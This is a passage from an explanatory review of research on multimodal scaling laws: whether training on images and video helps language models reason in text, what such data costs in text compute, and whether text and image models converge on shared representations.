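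Another possibility is that these laws leave out an important variable. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) notes that earlier studies never varied how much of the data was paired, such as a photograph with its caption, while keeping the amount of each modality fixed. In one of its experiments, a small network received pictures of digits and recordings of spoken digits. Some answers required only the picture or only the recording, but one required adding a digit from the picture to a digit from the recording. Unpaired examples helped with the answers that required only one input but never with the sum, and the network made no progress on the sum until it had about 2,900 different pairs.

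The networks were tiny classifiers, one with fewer than 500,000 parameters, so the exact threshold means little for a large model. But the general point seems likely to hold. If a skill depends on connecting what something looks like with what people write about it, a million hours of video without speech or captions may add very few of those connections, even though it adds many tokens.

### How much data each modality needs

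Tong and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a larger computing budget between a bigger model and more data. For each of several budgets, they trained models of different sizes, found the size with the lowest loss, and fitted a line through the results. They did this separately for text and images.

For text, the best amount of data grew as computing to the power 0.53 and the best model size as computing to the power 0.47, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues advised. For images, the powers were 0.63 and 0.37. With 100 times the computing, a developer would want about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much image data. The best model would be about 9 times larger for text but only 5 or 6 times larger for images, so one model can't be the best size for both.

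The gap widens as models grow. To see by how much, divide the data exponent by the model-size exponent, which gives the best amount of data for a model with N parameters:

text data ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

image data ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

image data ÷ text data ∝ N^0.57

The ratio of image data to text data that a model needs is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. The developer must either give the model too few images or use far more computing on text than is efficient. Tong and colleagues say that giving a trillion-parameter model enough visual data would take more computing and data than language pretraining uses today.

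Small errors in the exponents change these multiples a lot. If the image exponent were 0.61 instead of 0.63, the multiple for a trillion parameters would be about 20 instead of 51, and at 0.65 it would be about 150. Tong and colleagues report comparisons up to about 10²¹ operations, less than a five-hundredth of what was used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

They found that a mixture-of-experts model narrows the gap. An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One of Tong and colleagues' models has 13.5 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion on any one token. The extra parameters therefore add little computation per token, and image patches and words can go to different experts. In that model, most experts came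 to handle mainly text, and the later layers had more experts that handled images or both.

With a mixture of experts, the data exponents became 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. By the same calculation as before, the ratio of image data to text data would be about 5 times higher at 100 billion active parameters and 10 times higher at a trillion. The gap between the exponents narrowed mostly because text needed more data, which is a drawback for a developer who is short of text. If computing power grew 10,000-fold, the best amount of text would grow about 230-fold, compared with 130-fold for a dense model.

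Other researchers get quite different exponents.

| Study | What the model predicts in images | Data exponent, text | Data exponent, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Only the accompanying text | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | The image, from a noisy version | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, experts | The image, from a noisy version | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, experts | The next image code | 0.50 | 0.50 |
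| Wu and colleagues, experts | Only the accompanying text | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 |

The studies count parameters and computing differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But only Tong and colleagues' dense models show a large gap between text and images, so the gap may reflect their encoder and the task of removing noise more than images in general. A developer whose model only needs to read charts, not draw them, probably shouldn't base plans on the factor of 51.

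### What images cost in text

Wu and colleagues measured most directly how much adding multimodal data hinders a model's learning of text. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, with up to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens (images with captions, and documents that mix text and images). Then they estimated how much compute a model trained on each data mixture would need to reach the same loss on text as a model trained only on text.

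When multimodal tokens equalled 10 per cent of the text tokens, training required 4.7 per cent more computing in total. The increase was 9.8 per cent at 20 per cent and 16.9 per cent at 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues see this as good news, because simply adding the multimodal tokens to the original training run would require 10, 20 or 30 per cent more computing. The images, or something that comes with them, must be substituting for some of the text.

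Their figures can be split into what the developer spends on multimodal tokens and what those tokens save on text, both as a share of the text-only budget:

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Spent on multimodal tokens | Saved on text | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 27.0% | 10.1% | 16.9% |

Each unit of computing used on multimodal tokens saves half a unit on text at the lowest ratio and 0.37 units at the highest. The last increase, from 20 to 30 per cent, saves less than a fifth of the computing it adds. Multimodal data therefore saves some text computing here, unlike in Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, but the saving per unit falls quickly as the developer adds more.

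Even these rates may overstate how much the images help, because the multimodal tokens include captions and article text, which could account for some of the saving. The table also shows savings in computing, while a developer short of text wants to save text. In Wu and colleagues' fits, the best amount of text grows only as text computing to the power 0.35. If that relationship stays the same across mixtures, a 10 per cent saving in text computing corresponds to only about 4 per cent less text.

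Another limitation is that Wu and colleagues assume the loss on text has the same floor in every mixture and falls towards it at the same rate, which makes the percentage penalty identical at every scale. Images might lower the floor itself by supplying information that text lacks, but this method could not detect that. The result is therefore evidence about images as a replacement for text, and much weaker evidence about whether they add something new.

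Images and video look like a poor replacement for text. The earlier estimate that they would delay the shortage by about 1.6 years assumed that their tokens were worth as much as text tokens. At the best rate Wu and colleagues found, where each is worth half a text token, the delay would be about 13 months. Even that is generous, because the rate was already falling when multimodal tokens reached 30 per cent of the text, and the stock of images and video is over three times the text on the indexed web.

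Repetition won't add much to the visual data either. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over the same images was worth 63 per cent of a pass over new ones, and a third pass only 23 per cent. By their formula, unlimited repetition can at most double the value of a set of images, whereas Villalobos and colleagues thought it could increase the value of text up to fivefold. Khandelwal and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which may memorise repeated data faster than dense models do.

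A developer who had run out of new text but still had plenty of computing power might train on other kinds of data, even if it took a lot of that data to replace a little text. By these numbers, though, it would make sense to train on the existing text again first.

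## Whether training on images improves reasoning in text

The third step in the case for multimodal scaling is that learning transfers between modalities. Written questions are the most direct test of the information argument. If text leaves out things a model needs, a model that has trained on images should answer some written questions better than one that hasn't.

The obvious experiment is to train one model on text and another on the same text plus captioned photographs, then give both a written exam. If the second model scores higher, it may have learned from the photographs or only from the extra text in the captions. A caption such as "the cat is under the table, next to a red ball" can teach a model something about *under* and *next to* even without the photograph.

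### The same words with and without the pictures

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, dealt with this problem by training models in matched pairs. Both models in a pair read the same 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and the same captions and illustrated articles, in the same order. Only one also received the images. For the other, the researchers replaced every image patch with the same blank vector, called padding, which removed the picture but kept the sequence the same length. The captioned and illustrated material came to 75 billion tokens, including the image positions. As in the group's earlier study of how much training on images worsens performance on text, the models came in six sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters.

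Training on images made almost no difference to the loss on ordinary text. The gap between the two models ranged from −0.095 to +0.128 per cent and averaged −0.006 per cent. Images also did not clearly lower the floor of the text loss, which is E in the scaling law. The fitted floor was 1.829 with images and 1.831 with padding, though an estimate from models this small is uncertain.

The result also helps explain the saving in text computing that Wu and colleagues had found in July 2026. Blanking out the images left the loss on text unchanged, so that saving probably came almost entirely from the captions and articles. By this measure, the exchange rate w for the images themselves is about zero, and training on them would not delay the shortage of text.

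Scores on general benchmarks were also close. Across 15 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense, the largest model averaged 46.33 per cent when trained with images and 45.75 per cent when trained with padding.

Images did help the models predict the accompanying words. Padding raised the loss on captions and illustrated articles by about 3.6 per cent at the smallest computing budget and by 8.1 per cent at the largest, which was 24 times bigger. The gap grew roughly as computing to the power 0.25, so ten times the computing makes it about 1.8 times as large. Models trained with more computing evidently gain more from images. But the model has the picture as input when it predicts the caption, so these results are not evidence about text-only questions.

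### Why captions can do more harm than video

Tong and colleagues also found that training on images has little effect on how well a model predicts ordinary text. They report perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. At a perplexity of 13, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens.

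Adding raw video without text gave slightly lower perplexity on web text than training on text alone. Adding captioned images gave the highest perplexity of any mixture. Adding video, captioned images and recordings of robot navigation together gave perplexity only slightly higher than text alone.

They suspected that the captions caused the harm because they don't read like ordinary web pages. They measured the distance between their web text and three sets of captions. It was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for those from a stock-photo library and 0.286 for captions that an AI model had rewritten. The two more distant sets worsened perplexity more, especially on the private collection of notes. Three sets are not many for establishing a trend, but the padding experiment also suggests that the captions were responsible, because the image content neither helped nor hurt in that experiment.

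On the private notes, however, every multimodal mixture did worse than text alone, including the one with video. The direction of the effect also depends on the model's design. In Tong and colleagues' scaling experiments, at 10²¹ operations, multimodal training improved a dense model's perplexity on web text from 13.6 to 13.3 but worsened a mixture-of-experts model's from 12.0 to 12.3. These differences are small, so a developer who doubles the training data with video should expect a model that predicts text about as well as before.

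### Spatial questions without pictures

Average loss can hide an effect on the abilities that images should improve, because very little web text depends on picturing a scene. If one token in a thousand depended on it, and training on images cut the loss on those tokens by 5 per cent, the overall loss would fall by only 0.005 per cent, too little to notice. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the same pairs of models on 15 text-only benchmarks of spatial reasoning. In one, the model reads a series of steps and turns and must say whether they lead back to the start. In another, it reads a description of some coloured objects and answers questions about them.

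The largest model scored 44.25 per cent with images and 39.87 per cent with padding. The last column of the table shows the average gap across 13 copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training.

| Type of written task | With images (%) | With padding (%) | Gap at the end | Average gap in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation (which object is where) | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
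| Navigation (following a route) | 44.6 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Planning (stacking blocks) | 27.6 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Spatial relations | 44.0 | 41.2 | 2.8 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Geometry | 48.1 | 44.0 | 4.1 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Physical common sense | 61.2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | within 0.6 of zero |

The final gap of 4.4 points probably overstates the benefit. The overall gap was about zero after 150, 200 and 225 billion tokens and 2.4 points after 300 billion, and it averaged 1.9 points over the whole run. Scores on single benchmarks can also change a lot between one saved copy of a model and the next. Over the last 25 billion tokens, the image model's score for identifying shapes from their coordinates rose from 42 to 71 per cent, while the padding model's score for stacking blocks rose from 6 to 21 per cent.

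Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the gap would change in a second run. Gaps from single runs can mislead, as when the padding model finished 4.2 points ahead on BIG-Bench Hard, a general reasoning benchmark, which is not good evidence that images damage reasoning. The evidence for a real spatial benefit is its consistency. Images came out ahead at ten of the 13 points in training and at five of the six model sizes, and the three kinds of task with sustained gains all require keeping track of how things are arranged.

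The July study by Wu and colleagues had already found that multimodal models did better than text-only models on written questions about mazes and maps, and that their lead grew with model size. In that comparison, the text-only models had been trained without the images or their captions. When the text-only models were given the captions too, the largest multimodal model still scored 4.4 points higher on mazes and 1.3 points higher on maps, so the captions can't explain the whole lead.

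The block-stacking task shows in more detail what improved. The model reads a list of blocks and a target tower, then has to write out every move. For one tower of ten blocks, the image model wrote a correct 18-move plan in all four attempts. The padding model failed all four times, once by stopping after placing three blocks. Across all 1,964 attempts, the padding model wrote 1,121 plans that were legal but missed the target, compared with 523 for the image model.

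However, the image model broke the rules twice as often, in 882 plans against 427. Many of these plans involved lifting a block that still had another on top of it, a mistake that training on pictures might have been expected to prevent. The training seems to help instead with tracking the whole arrangement, and even there a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. The researchers read the explanations behind 27 correct answers from models of various sizes and found serious errors in nine.

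### What the spatial gain is worth

If the supply argument is right, an image token should be about as useful, relative to a text token, for every ability. The padding experiment allows a rough check. Between 125 billion and 325 billion tokens of training, the padding model gained 6.8 points on the spatial benchmarks. At that pace, gaining another 1.9 to 4.4 points would take about 55 to 130 billion more tokens. The images that produced an advantage of that size took up fewer than 75 billion. An image token therefore helped with spatial questions roughly as much as an ordinary training token, but it didn't help with predicting ordinary text.

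The scores are too noisy for the exact figures to mean much, but the information argument predicts a rate that differs this much between abilities.

These results do not support the stronger claim that text-only training has a ceiling which only images can raise. Without any images, spatial scores rose from 15.1 per cent for the smallest model to 39.9 per cent for the largest, which was still improving when training stopped. Scale raised scores far more than images did. The experiment also compared images with blanks, which no developer would choose as training data. A third model, trained with extra text in place of the blanks, would show whether images help more than additional text.

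These runs were small by current standards. The largest used about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the number used to train Chinchilla in 2022, and its 250 billion tokens of ordinary text are less than 1 per cent of Qwen3's training data. Images may help most when text is scarce. In 2024 Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas reported that images help a model learn word meanings when it has only a small sample of text. If the same is true of spatial skills, the advantage from images would fade as developers add text. It didn't fade during these runs, but a hundred times as much text may contain enough written directions and floor plans for a text-only model to catch up.

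### Removing the visual part of a trained model

A different kind of experiment interferes with a finished model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, started from the vectors that a multimodal model uses internally. They averaged the vectors for text, averaged those for images, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction v. Then they gave the model written questions and removed each vector's component along that direction:

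new h = h − (h · v) v

In Chameleon's 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy at judging whether a route returns to its start fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The same operation on LLaMA-7B, a matching model trained only on text, lowered accuracy on routes by just 2 points. Chameleon therefore seems to answer written questions about space partly with mechanisms it learned from training on images.

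In the Qwen family, by contrast, removing such a direction from the text-only models already hurt spatial tasks 18.5 to 34 points more than logic tasks, so multimodal training had strengthened something that text alone had produced. In Chameleon's 30-billion-parameter version, the usual method of finding the direction failed, and only a modified method worked. More importantly, damage from removing a direction doesn't show that the direction made the model better. Multimodal training could move an existing skill to a different part of the model without improving it, so the experiment supports Wu and colleagues' result but can't replace it.

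### Training on pages as pictures

Images of pages from scientific papers may be more useful than photographs for reasoning in text. The pages contain diagrams, tables and equations that a program can lose or garble when it extracts the words. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained models on the same scientific PDFs in two forms. One was text extracted by a parsing program, about 80 billion tokens. The other was images of the pages, about 20 billion tokens after a filter removed the blank areas. Both versions started from an existing model and also trained on the same 100 billion or so tokens of other text.

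The image version learns without captions or extracted words:

1. An encoder whose parameters stay fixed turns each part of the page into a vector.
2. The language model reads these vectors in order, from left to right and top to bottom, and predicts the next one.
3. The program compares the prediction with the true next vector and with vectors from elsewhere in the same batch. The loss is low if the true one is the closest match.

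If s is the similarity between the prediction and a candidate vector, the loss is

loss = −log [e^(s(true)/0.07) ÷ Σ e^(s(candidate)/0.07)]

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including the true one. Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same final training and tested them on written questions. These are the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions:

| Starting model | Base score | After parsed text | After page images |
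|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.84 | 76.24 | 79.29 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.06 | 74.94 | 77.08 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.46 | 30.24 | 33.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.71 | 43.88 | 47.10 |

All four models scored two to three points higher when trained on page images than on parsed text, with a quarter as many tokens. Three points on this test is about six questions, so the agreement between the models is more persuasive than any single result. For Qwen 3.5, about half of the difference arose because training on parsed text lowered the model's score. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because in a supplementary comparison with a text score identical to Qwen 3's, page images scored 75.95, only one point higher.

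In the Qwen 3.5 experiments, the target vectors came from a fixed encoder taken from a checkpoint of Qwen's own vision-language models. The encoder has 27 layers that each handle vectors of 1,152 numbers, the same dimensions as SigLIP 2, the language-trained encoder that Tong and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues don't report what their encoder had trained on, but an encoder from a vision-language model has almost certainly trained on images with text, and probably on documents.

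The image version was trained to predict the encoder's vectors, so it could pick up things the encoder had learned elsewhere, including how to recognise printed words. The text version had no such source, so the two versions differed in more than the form of the pages.

This may not explain the whole gain. If it did, an encoder should have helped Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, which are text-only models, more than Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, which had already trained with images. Yet the advantage of page images over parsed text was about the same, averaging 2.7 points for the text-only models and 2.9 for the others. Training an encoder from scratch on only these pages would be a cleaner test.

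Another missing comparison is a model trained on the 100 billion tokens of other text without the PDFs in any form. Machine-extracted pages made up nearly half of the parsed-text version's training, while images made up a sixth of the page-image version's training and had a low weight in the loss. Part of the page-image version's advantage could therefore come from disturbing the original model less.

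Even if the gain is real, it mostly concerns diagrams, equations and layout on pages made up largely of words. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with natural images or video. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a model with 397 billion parameters that the laboratory has since trained with the method. For a separate set of illustrated pages, the developers measured how well a language model predicted the text with and without the figures, and kept only pages where the figures improved the predictions by more than a threshold. Decorative pictures mostly failed this test, which suggests that a raw count of images overstates how many are useful.

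*MATRIX* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in materials science. Further training on image-based tasks improved a model's performance on written tasks, such as proposing hypotheses. But when the researchers shuffled the images and kept the correct answers, scores on the written tasks stayed fairly stable. As with captions, much of the improvement may have come from the text of the answers rather than the images.

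### From language to vision

Transfer in the other direction, from text to images, is much easier to find. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained models on a fixed 50 billion tokens of captioned images and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. Each increase in text improved scores on questions about images, particularly questions involving knowledge, charts or printed words.

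Training on text helped with more than questions whose answers are in words. It also made the models better at removing noise from images when they had no caption or prompt. The same trends appeared when the models read raw pixels, without an encoder that had already learned from captions.

When the researchers did the reverse, adding captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text, language scores fell slightly. They attributed this to the unusual text in captions, as Tong and colleagues had. Both tests added a new kind of data to a fixed amount of the original kind, so the models also trained for longer. Because this happened in both tests, it can't explain why the results differed.

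In a related experiment, Tong and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of the same material plus 80 billion of plain text, captioned images or video. All the mixed models, including the one with added plain text, scored higher than the first model on questions about pictures.

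*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), which draws on more than 100 controlled experiments, traces a language model's ability to reason about pictures mainly to code, mathematics and academic writing. A developer who wants a model that reasons well about images may therefore do better to add more of these kinds of text than more images. This counts against the view that text is a poor record of the world, since text evidently contains much of the structure that helps a model reason about pictures. Training on images has so far done little for reasoning in text, apart from some help with spatial questions.

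### Whether poor alignment is the cause

One possible explanation for the weak transfer from pictures to text is that captions leave out much of what pictures show. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, an essay by a researcher in multimodal learning, argues that a caption such as "a dog playing in a park" omits the breed, the pose, the light and the layout of the park, so the model gets little practice in connecting those details with words. Text seldom occurs naturally alongside other modalities, but video and audio often occur together. When a door slams on film, for example, the sound comes at the same moment, and nobody has to label it. The essay predicts that the strongest multimodal systems will eventually learn mainly from video and audio, and that people will use text to interact with them.

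The essay's claim that transfer of this kind "has not been observed at all" is too strong, since the padding experiment found some. But the explanation fits several results. Training on raw video, which has no text to connect with, barely changed text prediction. In Ma and Narayanan's small experiment, the network never learned from unpaired examples to combine a picture with a recording. Training on scientific pages, where the words and figures describe the same thing in detail, improved performance on difficult written questions.

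The transfer from language to vision is harder to reconcile with the idea that bad matching blocks learning between text and images. Bad matching should hinder both directions, yet text helps with images even when most of it has no picture attached. A defender could answer that a model may need only the general concepts in text to improve at pictures, whereas to improve at text it needs details that captions leave out, and it has no practice in putting those details into words. This reply is plausible, but it implies that the amount of detail in the words accompanying an image matters more than whether the match is natural.

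Much video contains language, because people talk about what they are doing, and this weakens the case for setting text aside. A cook who says "fold it in gently, or you'll knock the air out" supplies words, a movement and its result within a few seconds. One could test whether matching words to actions improves reasoning in text by training one model on narrated video and another on the same video with the narration shuffled between clips, then giving both the same written questions.

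## Whether models trained on different kinds of data learn the same thing

Training on images does little for a model's performance on text. One possible reason is that text already contains most of what the images would teach. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for a similar view, that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learned from text, images or anything else. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, text and images are two sets of shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the objects.

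A model's representation of a picture or a sentence is the vector it computes for it. Researchers can compare two models' representations by checking which items each model gives similar vectors. They can't compare the vectors number by number, because the vectors differ in length and each model uses its own coordinates.

### How to measure agreement

Huh and colleagues use a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. Take five photographs with captions. A vision model turns each photograph into a vector, a language model does the same for each caption, and we list the two nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The results might look like this (the example is invented):

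| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | Empty beach, wolf | Wolf, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf in snow | Ski slope, dog | Dog, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Cat on a sofa | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Empty beach | Dog, ski slope | Ski slope, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Ski slope | Wolf, empty beach | Empty beach, wolf | 2 of 2 |

The score is the average share:

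(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8

This is less impressive than it looks, because each item has only four possible neighbours, so picking neighbours at random would give an average score of 0.5. In general, the chance score for k neighbours among n items is k ÷ (n − 1). The order and distances of the neighbours don't affect the score.

Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, which puts the chance score at about 0.01. Each layer of a model has its own vectors, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. However, the top score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a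 real difference.

### Why text and images might lead to the same structure

Their theoretical argument starts from an idealised world made up of separate events. Suppose a dog and a lead each appear in 1 per cent of moments, and both appear in 0.5 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01 per cent. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures the excess:

PMI = log [P(both) ÷ (P(dog) × P(lead))] = log 50 ≈ 3.9

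Suppose a model is trained to tell whether two observations come from nearby moments or random ones. Huh and colleagues show that the best solution represents each observation as a vector, and the similarity of any two vectors equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of their observations plus a constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so do two sentences. A model trained on the pictures and a model trained on the sentences therefore learn the same similarities.

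The argument depends on that one-to-one match, in which neither the picture nor the sentence loses any information about the event, but real pictures and sentences do lose information. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when observations lose information, models can agree only as far as the observations overlap, and they found that more detailed captions raised the score. This limits what the derivation can prove here, because it assumes that text leaves nothing out, which supporters of the information argument deny.

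It also applies to models that learn by comparing pairs of observations, whereas language models predict the next token. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) address this difference in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing. They prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the training pairs relate the same states of one world and some technical conditions hold.

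Two captions of the same scene make a good pair because they share little except the scene. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the start of a document with its continuation, and these also share an author and word choice. A language model therefore uses some of its capacity on features that no picture has. But this theorem, too, assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the world, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption covers only part of a photograph.

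### What text reveals about colour, sound and place

Text-only models pick up some of the structure of things they have never sensed. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this with 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people. They placed the 18 most common colour words in a space where distance matches how different two colours look to people, then compared those distances with the distances between the same words inside text-only models.

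For the model BERT, the rank correlation was at most 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A linear formula for translating BERT's vectors into colour coordinates did much better, explaining about 75 percentage points more of the variation than the same kind of formula fitted to shuffled colours. But simple counts of which words appear near each colour word reached 70 to 72 points, so most of this structure is present in simple patterns of word use.

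*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compared similarity ratings from GPT models with people's ratings. The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, gave the best result for colour, but every model tested scored above 0.6 for colour. The correlations may vary across the senses because people can write down pitch and loudness as numbers, while few people describe timbre precisely.

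A lot of geography can be recovered just from counts of which words appear together. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran place names through Llama-2, recorded its internal vectors, and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude. Such formulas explained 88 to 91 per cent of the variation among places left out of the fitting. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test on the same 39,585 places with much simpler word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other. These explained 50 to 59 per cent. Llama-2 did better mostly because it put places in the right country, and every method was poor at ordering places within a country.

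*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation: how often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. Barenholtz treats such results as a reason to doubt that language models contain a map of the world. But if even crude word counts contain a rough map, a developer doesn't need satellite photographs to teach a model one, though they may be needed for a precise map.

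### How much of the agreement survives

Several groups have since rechecked the evidence that text and image models converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that bigger models can get higher similarity scores without their representations being more alike. Some measures give higher scores when the vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs is more likely to be high by chance.

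Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to see what each pair of models would score by chance, then corrected the scores accordingly. One of their measures, CKA, compares all the similarities between items at once. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and a score based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

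*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two things, because CKA covers the whole layout but also depends on distances. The team linked all the items in each model into a single network, using the shortest links that would connect everything, and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The agreement weakened sharply when the lengths of the links also had to match. The question about CKA isn't settled either, since *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the corrected CKA trend keeps the same direction when the data is prepared as Huh and colleagues did.

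Sample size is a more serious problem. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten and enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. The score for text and images fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but very low. Two models may choose the same neighbour in a small collection because nothing closer is available. With more to choose from, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the test isn't impossibly strict.

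When Koepke and colleagues compared each item's nearest 1 per cent of neighbours, a number that grows with the collection, the agreement between text and image models held steady. The models therefore agree on broad categories but much less on which items within them are most alike. Tests on up to 100,000 videos and sound recordings showed the same pattern.

A defender of convergence could blame the captions, which rarely mention a car's pose. Koepke and colleagues therefore had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Longer captions increased the agreement between text and image models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks every pair of photographs by similarity, text and image models then reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. Among photographs of the same kind of object they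 reached 77 to 85 per cent, so detailed captions seem to convey a good deal of the fine structure too. Two models can also hold the same information but arrange it differently, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that one lacks information the other has.

The trend among newer language models also depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that, on the original Wikipedia data, recent models no longer align better with vision as they improve at reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trend returned with careful descriptions written by people, with a correlation of 0.66 between alignment and scores on a test of general knowledge.

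The best pairs of separately trained models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues sampled 1,024 pairs at a time, so their results are about the same broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues found.

One experiment supports convergence by using a text-only model to change an image model's answer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words, which did not include "dog" or "elephant", to fit a rotation that maps these directions from the text-only Llama 3.1 to a model that reads images. When they subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result and added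 it to the image model's vectors for a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant".

The method also worked on image classifiers trained without text, for classes left out of the fitting. This is hard to explain unless the models share real structure. But telling dogs from elephants requires only broad categories, and people had chosen the categories the classifiers learned.

### What full or partial agreement would mean

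If models converged completely, pictures and text would be interchangeable evidence about the same world. Huh and colleagues accept this and expect a conversion ratio between pixels and words, which resembles the exchange rate in the supply argument. They suggest that combining modalities might mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs. Interchangeability also implies that text alone could be enough, though perhaps only in amounts that nobody has.

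Huh and colleagues compare the situation to a question William Molyneux asked in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. They predict that the person would fail at first but learn quickly, as children who gained sight did in a study they cite. A text-only model should likewise learn quickly from images, which fits the finding that training on text helps with pictures.

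The evidence so far suggests that text and image models partly converge. They largely share their categories, which may be why adding images barely changes how well a model predicts ordinary text. They differ more in the finer arrangement of their representations, so images may hold information that text does not. Some of that information may be useful, such as how blocks fit together, and some may not be, such as the angle of a parked car.

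### Why similar representations do not mean equal abilities

Even complete agreement on nearest neighbours would not show what the models can do. In the example with five photographs, a score of 1 would mean that both models group the same items together, but one of them might still be unable to count the animals or guess what the dog will do next.

Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the text that accompanies 940 million web images. Its neighbours matched those of a vision model better than Qwen2.5-72B's did, scoring 0.184 to Qwen's 0.154. Yet Qwen2.5-72B, which is 660 times larger, can write essays and programs, while the encoder only turns text into vectors.

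Ability and alignment often rise together, but not for every skill. Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and scores on school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues trained models on images of scientific pages. Agreement between matched images and text rose from 0.395 to 0.496 on 100 pairs, and scores on written questions rose too. They don't report the agreement for the model trained on extracted text, so we can't tell whether the increase in agreement was related to the better scores.

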